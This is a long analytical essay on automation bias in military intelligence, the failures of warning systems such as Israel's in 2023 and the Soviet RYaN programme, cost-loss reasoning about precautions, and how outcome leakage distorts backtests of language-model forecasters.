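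*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on AI systems. This can lead to errors of commission, where someone acts on a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, where someone does nothing because the machine gave no alarm. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* warns military leaders about both. Omission is probably the bigger danger when an adversary model is out of regime, because the model will often keep predicting the old, quiet behaviour.

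People also reject machines that are right, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it. The paper also cites a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If the same is true of forecasts about an opponent, a staff will trust its advisor most at the end of a long period of stable behavior by the opponent, just before that behavior changes.

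### Experiments with military participants

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 West Point cadets to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. Each cadet did ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, a decision aid offered its own identification, and the cadet could keep or change the answer. The researchers described the aid as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. Its advice was right or wrong at random. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

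The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice.

| Rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The totals seem to include rounds with correct advice, in which the AI could not have misled anyone, so 3.9% and 9.0% understate how often wrong advice succeeds. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores and other differences, they estimated 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. Part of the gap may still come from skill, since people who are guessing have little reason to resist advice. In practice rounds, the public chose correctly 52% of the time, barely better than guessing between two answers, while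 the cadets chose correctly 77% of the time.

Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. This is less certain, because the table appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. With five easier rounds each and AI advice in about 44% of them, 236 cadets would produce about 520 rounds with advice, almost exactly the total in the table. If the table does include rounds of agreement, a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and changed nothing would count as having rejected correct advice, and the 44.4% cannot be read as a measure of distrust.

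The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the aid was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Whether the aid was an AI or a human made little difference. In the experiment, the testing label was no guide to whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response to the label as a sign of sensible trust, which it might be outside the experiment. After an adversary's behavior shifts, an AI advisor's good test results are also a poor guide to whether its advice is right, because they come from before the shift.

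Training may not steadily reduce automation bias. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, tested 9,000 people in nine countries. The paper reports slight aversion to AI among people with the least experience of it, automation bias among those who knew a little, and a levelling off among those who knew most. A one-day introduction to AI might therefore make analysts more trusting without improving their judgment.

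*AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close copy of a real targeting aid. They showed more aversion to its recommendations than bias toward them, and were especially averse when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Explaining the recommendations reduced this aversion and made people evaluate them more thoughtfully. Behaviour in war may be different, though. In a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald, one soldier said that poorly trained troops in Gaza had attacked people whom an AI program called Lavender had flagged as likely militants, without corroborating its predictions at all.

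These results vary too much to give a single figure for automation bias. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites research in which people accepted demonstrably wrong automated recommendations 60 to 80% of the time, many times the cadets' rate. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with an AI's help. They missed 3.9% of opportunities to benefit from the AI, and it misled them on 1.7%. The rate evidently depends heavily on the task and the people. An aircraft identification made from a picture is also much easier to check than a forecast of what an opponent will do next month.

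### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode that September (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The account comes from anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

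*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote this up in the usual format for intelligence reports and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials examined the underlying intelligence more closely, found the chatbot's mistake and stopped the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

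This was an error of fact. China's behaviour had not changed, so a test for such changes would not have caught it. It got past people because commanders were used to trusting reports in that format, and the format hid where the conclusion had come from. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist quoted in Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026), says that text from language models "washes away signals about who the author is". A reader who can't tell whether a sentence came from an experienced analyst or a chatbot has lost a good reason to check it.

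The published accounts do not explain why officials looked again. The prospect of boarding a Chinese ship was probably part of the reason, since few people would order that without rereading the evidence. A forecast that an opponent will stay quiet leads to no operation, so nobody has a pressing reason to recheck the evidence. The officials could also check what the intelligence showed about the cargo, whereas nobody can check a forecast of an opponent's intentions in the same way before the event.

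Relying on a final check like this would be unwise. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the military had no joint guidelines for catching them.

### Did AI weaken Unit 8200's warnings?

The Washington Post investigation also makes a more serious charge, that reliance on AI helped Hamas surprise Israel in October 2023. Two former senior commanders told the newspaper that the focus on technology was a significant reason for the surprise. They meant that it had eroded a "culture of warning" at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, not that a program had made a bad forecast. In that culture, junior analysts could go over their superiors' heads to brief top commanders. As evidence of the change, they said that an experienced analyst who had found Hamas's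 plans could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. The analyst sounds like V, whose superiors had put off discussing the findings until after the holidays.

Some details in the NZ Herald article make the charge plausible. Yossi Sariel, who took command of the unit in 2021, was enthusiastic about AI. Three people familiar with the reorganisation said the unit cut Arabic specialists, removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI, and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. By October 2023, 60% of its staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of a decade earlier. Reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official said.

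The army called claims that its use of AI endangers lives "off the mark" and said the tools had made its work more accurate and reduced collateral damage. An intelligence official added that an officer must approve every recommendation. These replies are about choosing targets, so they don't address the claim about warnings. Sariel declined to comment.

The inquiries into the attack give more weight to fixed assumptions than to AI. None of the six causes that Turgeman's panel listed is AI, although "a flawed organisational culture" could cover a unit that had stopped listening to its analysts. Warnings also failed where Unit 8200's software had no obvious role. Officers dismissed the border sentries' warnings, and the Shin Bet set aside a source it considered credible. A senior officer read V's warning in July and called the scenario imaginary. In 1973, when no AI was involved, a lieutenant's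 papers on Egypt's war preparations went to his superior and had no effect.

The belief that Hamas wanted calm is therefore enough to explain why officers rejected the warnings that reached them. The reorganisation may have made the problem worse by removing people who would have objected, but the evidence for this comes from the recollections of former officers, at least some of whom had disliked the change. Records of how often junior analysts briefed senior commanders directly before and after 2021 would be much better evidence, but no published account includes them. According to Ynet's *'Man replaced by machine'*, the unit has since tried to recruit more Arabic speakers, some of them to evaluate and criticise its AI systems. This suggests that the unit saw a weakness, but it doesn't show that the weakness caused the surprise.

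### Working practices and what they cost

An analyst should write down a forecast before seeing the advisor's. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites experiments in which the order of information alone could shape analysts' hypotheses, so seeing the advisor's answer first is likely to influence how an analyst interprets everything read afterwards. Wrong advice misled few of the West Point cadets, who all answered before they saw any advice. But because no cadets saw the advice first, the experiment doesn't show how much answering first helped.

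Recording a forecast takes a few minutes, but people may then defend what they wrote against better advice. The staff can reduce this risk by letting analysts revise their forecasts freely, as long as they keep the original and note which evidence changed their minds. The staff can also use the originals to compare the analysts' Brier scores with the advisor's.

Every forecast should list its sources and their dates, and mark any passage that a machine wrote. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) found that giving people information about the task's surroundings helped them notice when the AI was wrong and reduced over-reliance, without adding much work. Dates help the staff spot stale facts. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three American senators asked for investigations into the ship incident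 and into press reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, in Iran. If the advisor's forecast depends on the opponent's need for trade, the staff needs to know when anyone last had evidence of that need, not just the date of the newest source.

Checking sources also helps analysts catch material that a language model has added from its training data. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, tested a German tool that summarises reports and answers questions with references to the original texts. They found that under some settings the summaries included too much from the model's training data. If an opponent has changed, such a summary could mix the opponent's old habits into a report of new behaviour, and only a reader who opens the original would notice.

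Checking originals takes time, and some readers won't have clearance for secret sources. Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A short list of dated sources is therefore safer than a fluent justification written by the model.

The staff should record every explained-away exception in one place. Each entry needs the date, the sign, the innocent explanation, who accepted it and what would show it to be false. Nobody seems to have kept such a list in 2023. If five explanations are unrelated and each is 80% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 33% (0.8⁵). The staff has then probably misunderstood something, although that does not mean an attack is coming.

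No experiment has tested such a log. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose something similar for commanders, a record of decisions that notes possible biases, but they argue for it without reporting a trial. The log takes someone's time every day. It will also fill up when the adversary model is sound, because odd reports come in every week. The staff should therefore start it in a quiet period to learn how many entries a normal month brings. Otherwise, a long list will alarm newcomers, and everyone else will get used to it.

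Some analysts should work without the tool. People who use an AI that has read the same reports as they have tend to treat its opinion as new evidence, a mistake called correlation neglect. For example, a report with a likelihood ratio of 10 should raise the chance of an attack from 1% to about 9%. An analyst who also counts the advisor's reaction to that report as separate, equally strong evidence will arrive at about 50%. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) identifies two ways to improve such teams: reducing the overlap in information and calibrating trust better, so that people follow whichever answer is more likely to be right, their own or the AI's. But people need to know how accurate the AI is to calibrate their trust, and they no longer know this after the adversary's behavior shifts.

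The independent group should include people who can read the opponent's language. An internal audit of Unit 8200's systems found that some of them misinterpreted important Arabic slang, and one person familiar with the work said that software could not detect when Hamas members said "watermelons" to mean bombs.

Nitzl and colleagues' experiment suggests what analysts lose by working without AI. They gave 30 people 50 news articles and a set of intelligence questions about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria, and let some of them use an AI tool. Under time pressure, those with the tool produced better assessments. So an independent group working without AI will probably be slower or less thorough, and a staff that sets one up gives up some everyday quality for protection against the advisor's mistakes. The group also has to form its own view of the opponent, which can be wrong too. In 2023,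 many officers reached the wrong conclusion about Hamas without using a chatbot.

Finally, an analyst who disagrees needs a way to reach the person who decides. The experience of 2023 is the main evidence for this, but it also shows that a warning can arrive and still fail if the reader may dismiss it in a sentence. The decision-maker should have to reply in writing by a fixed date, and before any holiday or exercise that the warning mentions. Rather than just calling the warning "imaginary", the reply should identify the evidence against it and what new sign would change the answer.

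The obvious drawback is the time senior officers would spend on these warnings. If 40 analysts may each send two direct warnings a year, the decision-maker could receive 80, which would take 40 hours at half an hour each. Most will be false alarms, so Betts's caution that readers stop believing warnings applies here too. But if the staff records every warning, the reply and what later happened, it will eventually know how often its junior analysts are right when they object, which the inquiries into 1973 and 2023 could not establish.

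## Deciding what to do when a warning sounds

A warning may come from a sergeant's email, a statistical monitor or a language model whose answers no longer make sense. Whoever receives it can easily confuse the conclusion that the staff can no longer trust its adversary model with the conclusion that the opponent is about to attack.

Opponents break with their habits for many reasons. They run short of fuel, appoint a new admiral or decide to negotiate. Suppose a monitor's alarm leaves the staff 60% sure that its model is out of regime. If it is, the staff puts the chance of an attack in the coming month at 5%, and if it isn't, at 0.5%. The overall chance is

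0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 0.5% = 3.2%.

So the model is probably wrong, and an attack is still unlikely.

The 60% justifies widening the forecasts, so the commander should hear "between 0.5% and 5%" instead of a 0.5% chance of attack. The 60% also justifies collecting new intelligence and a review by people who know the opponent, because the staff needs to find out how the opponent behaves now, even if it has become friendlier. Mobilisation helps only if an attack is coming, so the decision to mobilise should depend on the 3.2%.

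### What a warning is worth

Suppose attacks occur in 1% of months. A monitor warns of 80% of them in time to act, but it also gives a false alarm in 10% of quiet months. Over 1,000 months, it warns of eight of the ten attacks and gives false alarms in 99 of the 990 quiet months. Only 8 of the 107 warnings, or about 7.5%, are followed by an attack. A commander who has heard that the monitor "catches 80% of attacks" could easily think a warning means an 80% chance of an attack.

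Whether 7.5% is high enough to act on depends on the action. If a precaution costs *C* and would avert a loss of *L* in an attack, and the chance of attack is *p*, the precaution pays on average when

*p* × *L* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / *L*.

Under the cost-loss rule, a precaution is worth taking when the chance of attack exceeds its cost divided by the loss it would avert. If it costs 1 and averts a loss of 50, that threshold is 2%, so the warning justifies it. If it costs 20, the threshold is 40%, and the warning doesn't justify it. Over the 1,000 months, taking the cheaper precaution at every warning would cost 107 and avert losses of 400. Taking the more expensive one would cost 2,140 and avert the same losses.

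The rule depends only on how bad the avoidable damage would be relative to the precaution, so the staff doesn't have to put a monetary value on a war. If half the staff thinks the damage would be 20 times as bad as a month of cancelled leave, and the other half thinks 100 times, their thresholds are 5% and 1%. A 7.5% chance is above both, so under the rule both halves would cancel leave.

The base rate is the least reliable number in the calculation, because the 1% comes from the old regime, which may just have ended. If attacks now come in 5% of months, the same warning means a 30% chance of attack. If they come in one month in 1,000, the chance is 0.8%, too low to justify even the cheap precaution. The expensive precaution becomes worthwhile once the base rate reaches about 7.7%. Staff can repeat the calculation with several base rates to see whether their decision changes.

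### A ladder of responses

The staff can work out these thresholds and put its responses in order during a quiet period. The numbers below are invented, and each loss is only the additional loss from adding that response to the ones above it.

| Response | What it depends on | Cost | Loss averted | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review the evidence and collect more | Model out of regime | 0.1 | 1 | 10% |
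| Widen the forecasts and use the fallback | Model out of regime | 0.2 | 1 | 20% |
| Cancel leave and check call-up lists | Attack | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Move a brigade to the border | Attack | 5 | 50 | 10% |
| Call up the reserves | Attack | 20 | 50 | 40% |

The monitor's warning alone justifies cancelling leave but no stronger step. If a field hospital then appears near the border, and one is ten times as likely to appear before an attack as otherwise, the chance of attack rises from 7.5% to about 45%, provided the hospital and the warning are independent evidence. That is enough to call up the reserves. Without the warning, the hospital would put the chance at about 9%, which is not quite enough to move the brigade.

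These calculations also depend on how long each response takes. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) explains that in 1973 Israel counted on 48 hours' notice to call up its reserves and get them to the front. A response that takes 48 hours comes too late if the evidence for it arrives 12 hours before the attack. The smaller steps should therefore include whatever makes the larger ones faster. If checking the lists and finding the buses in advance cuts a call-up from 48 hours to 30, the commander can wait 18 hours longer for better evidence.

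Proctor argues that a warning should prompt a distinct decision, and a ladder makes that easier because the recipient knows which decision to make. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, suggests asking four questions before acting on an AI-enabled warning. Can others see the response? Can the state reverse it? Does it create commitments that are hard to undo? Does it narrow later options before anyone understands what is happening? The answers should inform the estimate of how much harm the response would do if the warning were wrong. A government can restore cancelled leave with a phone call, but a public promise to an ally may still bind it after the warning has turned out to be wrong.

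### Precautions that raise the danger

A precaution can also make an attack more likely if the opponent mistakes it for preparation for war. As RSIS points out, extra surveillance can look like a search for targets, and talks with allies like the start of a coalition. Israeli commanders worried about this on the night before the Hamas attack, and it was one reason they did so little.

The calculation can include the risk that a precaution makes an attack more likely. Suppose an attack would do 200 of damage, and cancelling leave would avert 50 of it but cause 1 of disruption. If the opponent notices and the chance of attack rises by two percentage points, expected damage rises by 0.02 × 150 = 3, because an attack would still do 150 of damage. The precaution now has to avert more than 4 on average, so the chance of attack above which it is worth taking rises from 2% to 8%. At 7.5%, it is no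 longer worth taking. If the chance of attack rises by only one point, the threshold is 5%, and the precaution is still worth taking.

Visible preparations can also deter an attack, which lowers the threshold instead. To judge which effect is more likely, the staff has to predict how the opponent will react, and it has just stopped trusting the model it used to make those predictions. This is a good reason to start with steps the opponent can't see.

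The staff should also log its own moves alongside the opponent's. If the staff sends a brigade to the border and the opponent puts its troops on alert in response, the monitor will record another forecasting error. Without the log, the staff may mistake that reaction for a second, independent warning.

### RYaN and the fear of a first strike

The Soviet Union made the opposite error from Israel's with its RYaN programme in the early 1980s. RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", was meant to give early warning of a surprise Western strike. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), reports that in May 1982 the heads of the Warsaw Pact's intelligence agencies drew up recommendations for cooperating on early warning. In February 1983 the KGB, the Soviet security service, sent instructions and a list of indicators to some of its posts abroad.

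The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) covered political and military activity, intelligence services and civil defence. According to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, the KGB's catalogue had 292 indicators, many of them about offices and buildings in Washington, including the White House car park. Miles also lists blood drives, the evacuation of museums and the mass slaughter of livestock.

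The KGB also had a computer model. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990) describes it as a program to measure the balance of power and warn when Soviet weakness might justify striking first. It reportedly held 40,000 weighted items and set American power at 100. The experts who ran it considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and dangerously inferior below 40, and by 1984 the Soviet score was 45.

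That score measured strength, and the KGB's analysts linked it to war by assuming that the United States might attack if it got far enough ahead. A falling score would therefore have looked like a sign of an approaching attack even if American intentions had not changed. The board could not establish how much the score influenced the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's top committee.

The reporting system probably made the fear worse. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that posts abroad had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. According to the board, Moscow praised the London post for passing on a story about a campaign for blood donors. Blood drives are about as common in peacetime as before a war, so a hundred such reports should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of the risk of war. But the number of reports would have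 kept rising as Moscow demanded more.

*Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records talks between East German intelligence and the KGB's General Shapkin, who warned that a large number of indicators could mislead them. About a third of the West's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a decision to attack might not produce every sign on the list. Shapkin wanted to keep only the signs of preparations that a surprise attack would require. This rule is useful but incomplete, because it doesn't consider how often a sign appears when no attack is coming. If a sign must appear before any attack, its absence is very reassuring. But if it also appears in half of the months when no attack is coming, seeing it only doubles the odds of an attack.

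### How close did it come to war?

Historians agree that RYaN existed but dispute what it did. The argument centres on Able Archer 83, an exercise from 7 to 11 November 1983 in which NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that the Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert and took other steps it had previously taken only in real crises. The board concluded that key Soviet leaders feared a first strike, and that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger". In their 1984 estimates, American intelligence analysts had dismissed Soviet talk of war as propaganda.

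Miles argues that the Soviet leadership never feared an attack under cover of the Able Archer exercise. In this account, RYaN was still a research project in 1983, and the KGB did not settle the list of 292 indicators until 1986. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence said that the central decisions about RYaN were still to come. The Politburo's next two meetings dealt mainly with domestic matters. When a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles that September, the duty officer dismissed the report as false, and the General Staff accepted his judgment at once.

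Miles also says that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to simulated nuclear strikes. Anyone who feared a real attack should have been most afraid then. According to the board's report, Soviet forces returned to normal on 11 November, which would weaken this argument.

The evidence that Moscow came close to launching is weak. Most of it goes back to Gordievsky, who described an urgent telegram that nobody has found in the archives. But the KGB's own archives remain closed, and Miles relies partly on interviews with former officials who may have preferred not to look frightened. The evidence is much better that Soviet leaders feared falling behind and searched hard for signs of an attack. By August 1984, according to Wolf, the KGB had set aside 300 posts for RYaN.

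The board's main complaint was about American methods. It listed three possible explanations for Soviet behaviour: propaganda, a power struggle in the Kremlin, or real fear. It wanted analysts to estimate how likely each one was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. This is close to the cost-loss rule. Even if real fear was the least likely explanation, it was the most dangerous one to miss, so it could justify a small precaution. Miles reports that the National Security Council had taken one by keeping President Reagan and other senior figures out of Able Archer to signal that it was only a rehearsal.

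During the exercise, the American officers in charge saw signs of the Soviet alert and did not respond. The board thought they were right, but said they had acted on instinct because nobody had told them what such an alert might mean. A ladder agreed in advance should therefore include the option of deliberately not responding and explain the reasons for it.

### Waiting for certainty

Some commanders respond to doubt by waiting until they are certain. Copple describes a planning meeting at which American officers spent more than 90 minutes trying to define "unambiguous warning" and by the end disagreed more than when they started.

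With a base rate of 1%, a commander who wants to be 95% sure of an attack needs evidence that is about 1,900 times as likely to appear before an attack as at other times. Three independent warnings as good as the monitor's would raise the probability to only 84%, so the commander would need a fourth. An opponent who hides its preparations is unlikely to reveal that much evidence while there is still time to act on it.

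Even good evidence does not convince everyone. American and British intelligence warned of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine three months ahead, and field hospitals went up near the border days before it began. France and Germany were still caught off guard because, in Copple's account, they refused to believe that Vladimir Putin was serious. Copple recommends basing military plans on the opponent's posture and readiness rather than on unambiguous warning. This is sound advice, but acting on ambiguous warning will often mean responding to attacks that never come, which is practical only if the first steps use few resources.

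### Warning fatigue

A monitor that works as designed can look useless for years. The monitor in the example gives a warning about every nine months, and there is a 46% chance that the first ten warnings will all be false. Ten warnings take almost eight years, and by then few of the people who set up the monitor are likely to be in the same job. One expensive false alarm can also do lasting damage, as the spring 1973 alert did when it raised the standing of the man who had doubted the warnings.

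An opponent can cause this fatigue on purpose. Copple writes that Egypt began holding yearly exercises near the Suez Canal in the late 1960s so that Israel would get used to seeing troops there. About a week before the 1973 war, Egypt announced that it was mobilising reservists for that year's exercise. On 4 October, two days before the attack, it appeared to send 20,000 of them home.

Making the monitor stricter reduces false alarms, but it can also miss more attacks. Suppose a stricter setting cuts false alarms from 10% of quiet months to 2%, but catches only 50% of attacks instead of 80%. With the cheap precaution, the original setting saves 293 over 1,000 months, after paying for the precautions, and the stricter one saves 225. The original setting is therefore better unless people ignore more than about 23% of its warnings.

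It also helps to tell commanders in advance how many false alarms to expect, here slightly more than one a year, so that the first few surprise them less. If four come in one year, the staff has a reason to check whether the monitor is faulty or the opponent's ordinary behaviour has changed.

### When to trust the model again

A quiet month after a warning is a poor reason to go back to the old model, because quiet months are common after a shift too. The staff can instead keep running the old model and record its forecasts without using them.

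In the patrol example, where the miss rate rises from 10% to 40% after a shift, each correct forecast multiplies the odds that the model fits by 1.5, and each miss divides them by 4. If the staff starts at a probability of 50%, eight correct forecasts in a row raise it to 96%. With one miss along the way, getting above 95% takes eleven correct forecasts. At one patrol a week, that means two to three months.

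An opponent preparing an attack may stage those eight ordinary patrols, so the staff should restore trust one task at a time. It can use the model's patrol forecasts again after a run of accurate ones, but it should not rely on the forecast of war until it can explain the errors. If the cause was a database that still showed a missile battery in its old position, the staff can correct the entry and rerun the failed forecasts in a day. If the developers have retrained the model on the opponent's new behaviour, the staff should treat it as a new model. The retraining cases can't also serve as evidence that it works.

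The decision to end the precautions should be separate from the decision about the model. Reservists can go home once the chance of attack no longer justifies keeping them, even if the model is still in doubt. The staff should also set a date for deciding whether to repair the model, replace it or put it back into use. Without a date, people may go back to using the old model just because its forecasts are more precise than the fallback's.

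## Testing a warning method before relying on it

The calculations about acting on a warning assumed a monitor that catches 80% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 10% of quiet months. A staff has to measure these rates for its own method without waiting for several wars. It can replay past crises and run exercises, but both can easily make a method look better than it is.

### Replaying past cases

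In a replay, or backtest, the staff picks a past date, gives the method only the information available then, and records its forecast, then moves the date forward and repeats. If the staff replays only famous surprises such as October 1973, a monitor that sounds an alarm every week will score perfectly. The replay should therefore also include quiet periods and crises that passed without an attack, such as the Egyptian preparations of spring 1973.

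The share of warnings that are right depends on how common attacks are. Suppose the staff replays ten months with attacks and ten without, and the monitor gives eight correct warnings and one false one. In this test, 89% of its warnings are right. If attacks occurred in only 1% of months in real use, the same catch rate and false-alarm rate would make only 7.5% of warnings right. The staff can therefore use a balanced test to estimate those two rates, but not the share of warnings that will be right in real use.

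Good cases for testing a warning method are scarce. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, a joint report of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) and the Alan Turing Institute, found that most repositories of conflict data hold dozens or hundreds of samples at best, not the tens of thousands they would like. They also found that hardly anyone systematically records what keeps a country stable or calms a crisis, so quiet cases are especially scarce. A staff can add its own cases by drawing dates at random from its files before anyone looks up what happened next.

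Testers who freeze the information have to date each report by when it reached the staff, not by when the events it describes took place. The files may also be incomplete, as Ben Porat found after 1973.

When a warning method is tested on past cases, web searches are especially likely to reveal what happened later, even if they are limited to earlier dates. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "Nihon Hidankyo" with the dates limited to January to September 2024, and got a page that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, announced that October. Correctly dated pages can leak information too, because search engines use later data to rank old pages. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic. A fixed archive with a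 simple word-matching search is safer, though it finds fewer relevant pages.

A test question can reveal its own answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If a test held in 2025 includes that question with a known answer, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Similarly, if a replay in 2026 includes the question "Will the opponent attack before 2030?" with a known answer, the answer must be yes. The staff should use only questions for which every possible answer could be settled by the day of the test. It should also avoid writing questions from later news, because someone is unlikely to ask whether bridging units will cross at one particular village at dawn without knowing that they did.

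### Scoring the replay

Balakrishnan and colleagues complain that inconsistent performance measures make warning systems hard to compare. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, lists lead time, accuracy, and the rates of false positives and false negatives on its *Anticipatory Intelligence* page. To test how well a method detects shifts, the staff needs to measure false alarms per quiet year, detection delay, and the Brier score before and after the shift. It should compare the method's Brier score with that of a simple baseline.

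Average delay is misleading if it leaves out the shifts that the method never caught. A monitor that catches five out of ten shifts, each after two weeks, has a shorter average delay than one that catches all ten after four weeks, but most commanders would prefer the second. The date of a shift may also be in dispute, since historians can seldom name the day a government changed its mind. The staff can measure the delay from the earliest and the latest plausible dates and report both figures.

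If the staff adjust the alarm threshold until the monitor does well on one set of cases, they have to test it on a different set.

### When the model already knows the ending

A language model given a file from September 1973 has already been trained on many accounts of what happened that October. This problem is called leakage, which means that the training text contains information from after the forecast date. The obvious remedy is to tell the model to disregard later events.

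In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this with nine models and 477 forecasting questions. Some questions had resolved before any model's training ended, and the rest resolved after every model's training had ended. Human forecasters found the two sets about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243. The models averaged about 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of the gap overall. It closed 91% on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, presumably because the training text covers wars and elections heavily.

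On questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training ended in September 2024, scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions too recent for either model to have seen the answers, GPT-5.1 did slightly better. This makes it hard to attribute DeepSeek-V3.2's lead on the 2024 questions to the questions themselves.

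You can't detect the problem by reading the model's reasoning. Models trained to reason at length mentioned later events in only 1.2% of their answers, but they kept a larger unexplained advantage on old questions than the other models did.

Other experiments show where the instruction fails. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports that it worked about 82.5% of the time when the question was directly about the forbidden fact, but only about 19.2% of the time when the fact affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020. If it answers 2021, it is using information about the pandemic. Warning tests mostly involve the second kind of question, because the staff asks what the troop movements mean, not whether the war happened.

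Better wording helps. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked a model whether particular wars, battles and other events had ever occurred, with a cutoff date no later than the year of the event. Having the model first state its cutoff date and then recall relevant facts with their years raised the share of correct denials from 72% to 90%. The model still failed one time in ten, even though direct questions like these are the easy kind.

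### Why surprise attacks are the worst cases to replay

A model doesn't have to remember the outcome clearly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe a leaked forecast as a mixture:

leaked forecast = (1 − *w*) × honest forecast + *w* × outcome

If the outcome is coded as 1 or 0, and knowing it moves the model's forecast a fraction *w* of the way towards it, the Brier score, which measures error, is (1 − *w*)² times what it would have been without that knowledge. Moving the forecast halfway therefore cuts the score by three-quarters.

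Suppose an honest forecaster would have given a surprise attack a 5% chance, for a Brier score of 0.90. If leaked knowledge of the outcome gets half the weight (*w* = 0.5), the forecast rises to 52.5% and the score improves to 0.23. If the honest forecast was already 90%, the same leak improves the score by less than 0.01. Leakage therefore improves a model's score most on events that surprised people at the time and were widely written about afterwards, which are the events a staff most wants to replay.

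Zhang and Stadie checked this by training two copies of a model on the same text, except that some documents in one copy's text stated how events had turned out. With the largest number of such documents, that copy's advantage over the other was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest. The formula predicted the pattern but overestimated the gain on the hardest questions.

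Comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff is not enough to test for leakage. Four of five leading models did better on older questions even when every question had resolved after their training ended, because a model's training data is a better guide to the world just after its cutoff than to the world a year later. The staff also needs an outside reference, such as a similar model with a different cutoff. Using references like this, Zhang and Stadie found a clear sign of leakage in one recent model, GPT-5.5, and none in several others. Their tests could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05, so the other models may also have some leakage.

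### What each remedy loses

The cleanest test uses events that happened after the model's training ended. Li and colleagues did this for the Iran war by limiting the news to what was available at each of 11 moments. The published cutoff is only a guide to when training ended. GPT-4o's was October 2023, but when Paleka and colleagues told it that its knowledge ran to November, it described a summit held on 15 November. It may have guessed, since the press had discussed the meeting earlier. Paleka and colleagues suggest using events from at least a few months after the published cutoff, or from after the model's release date.

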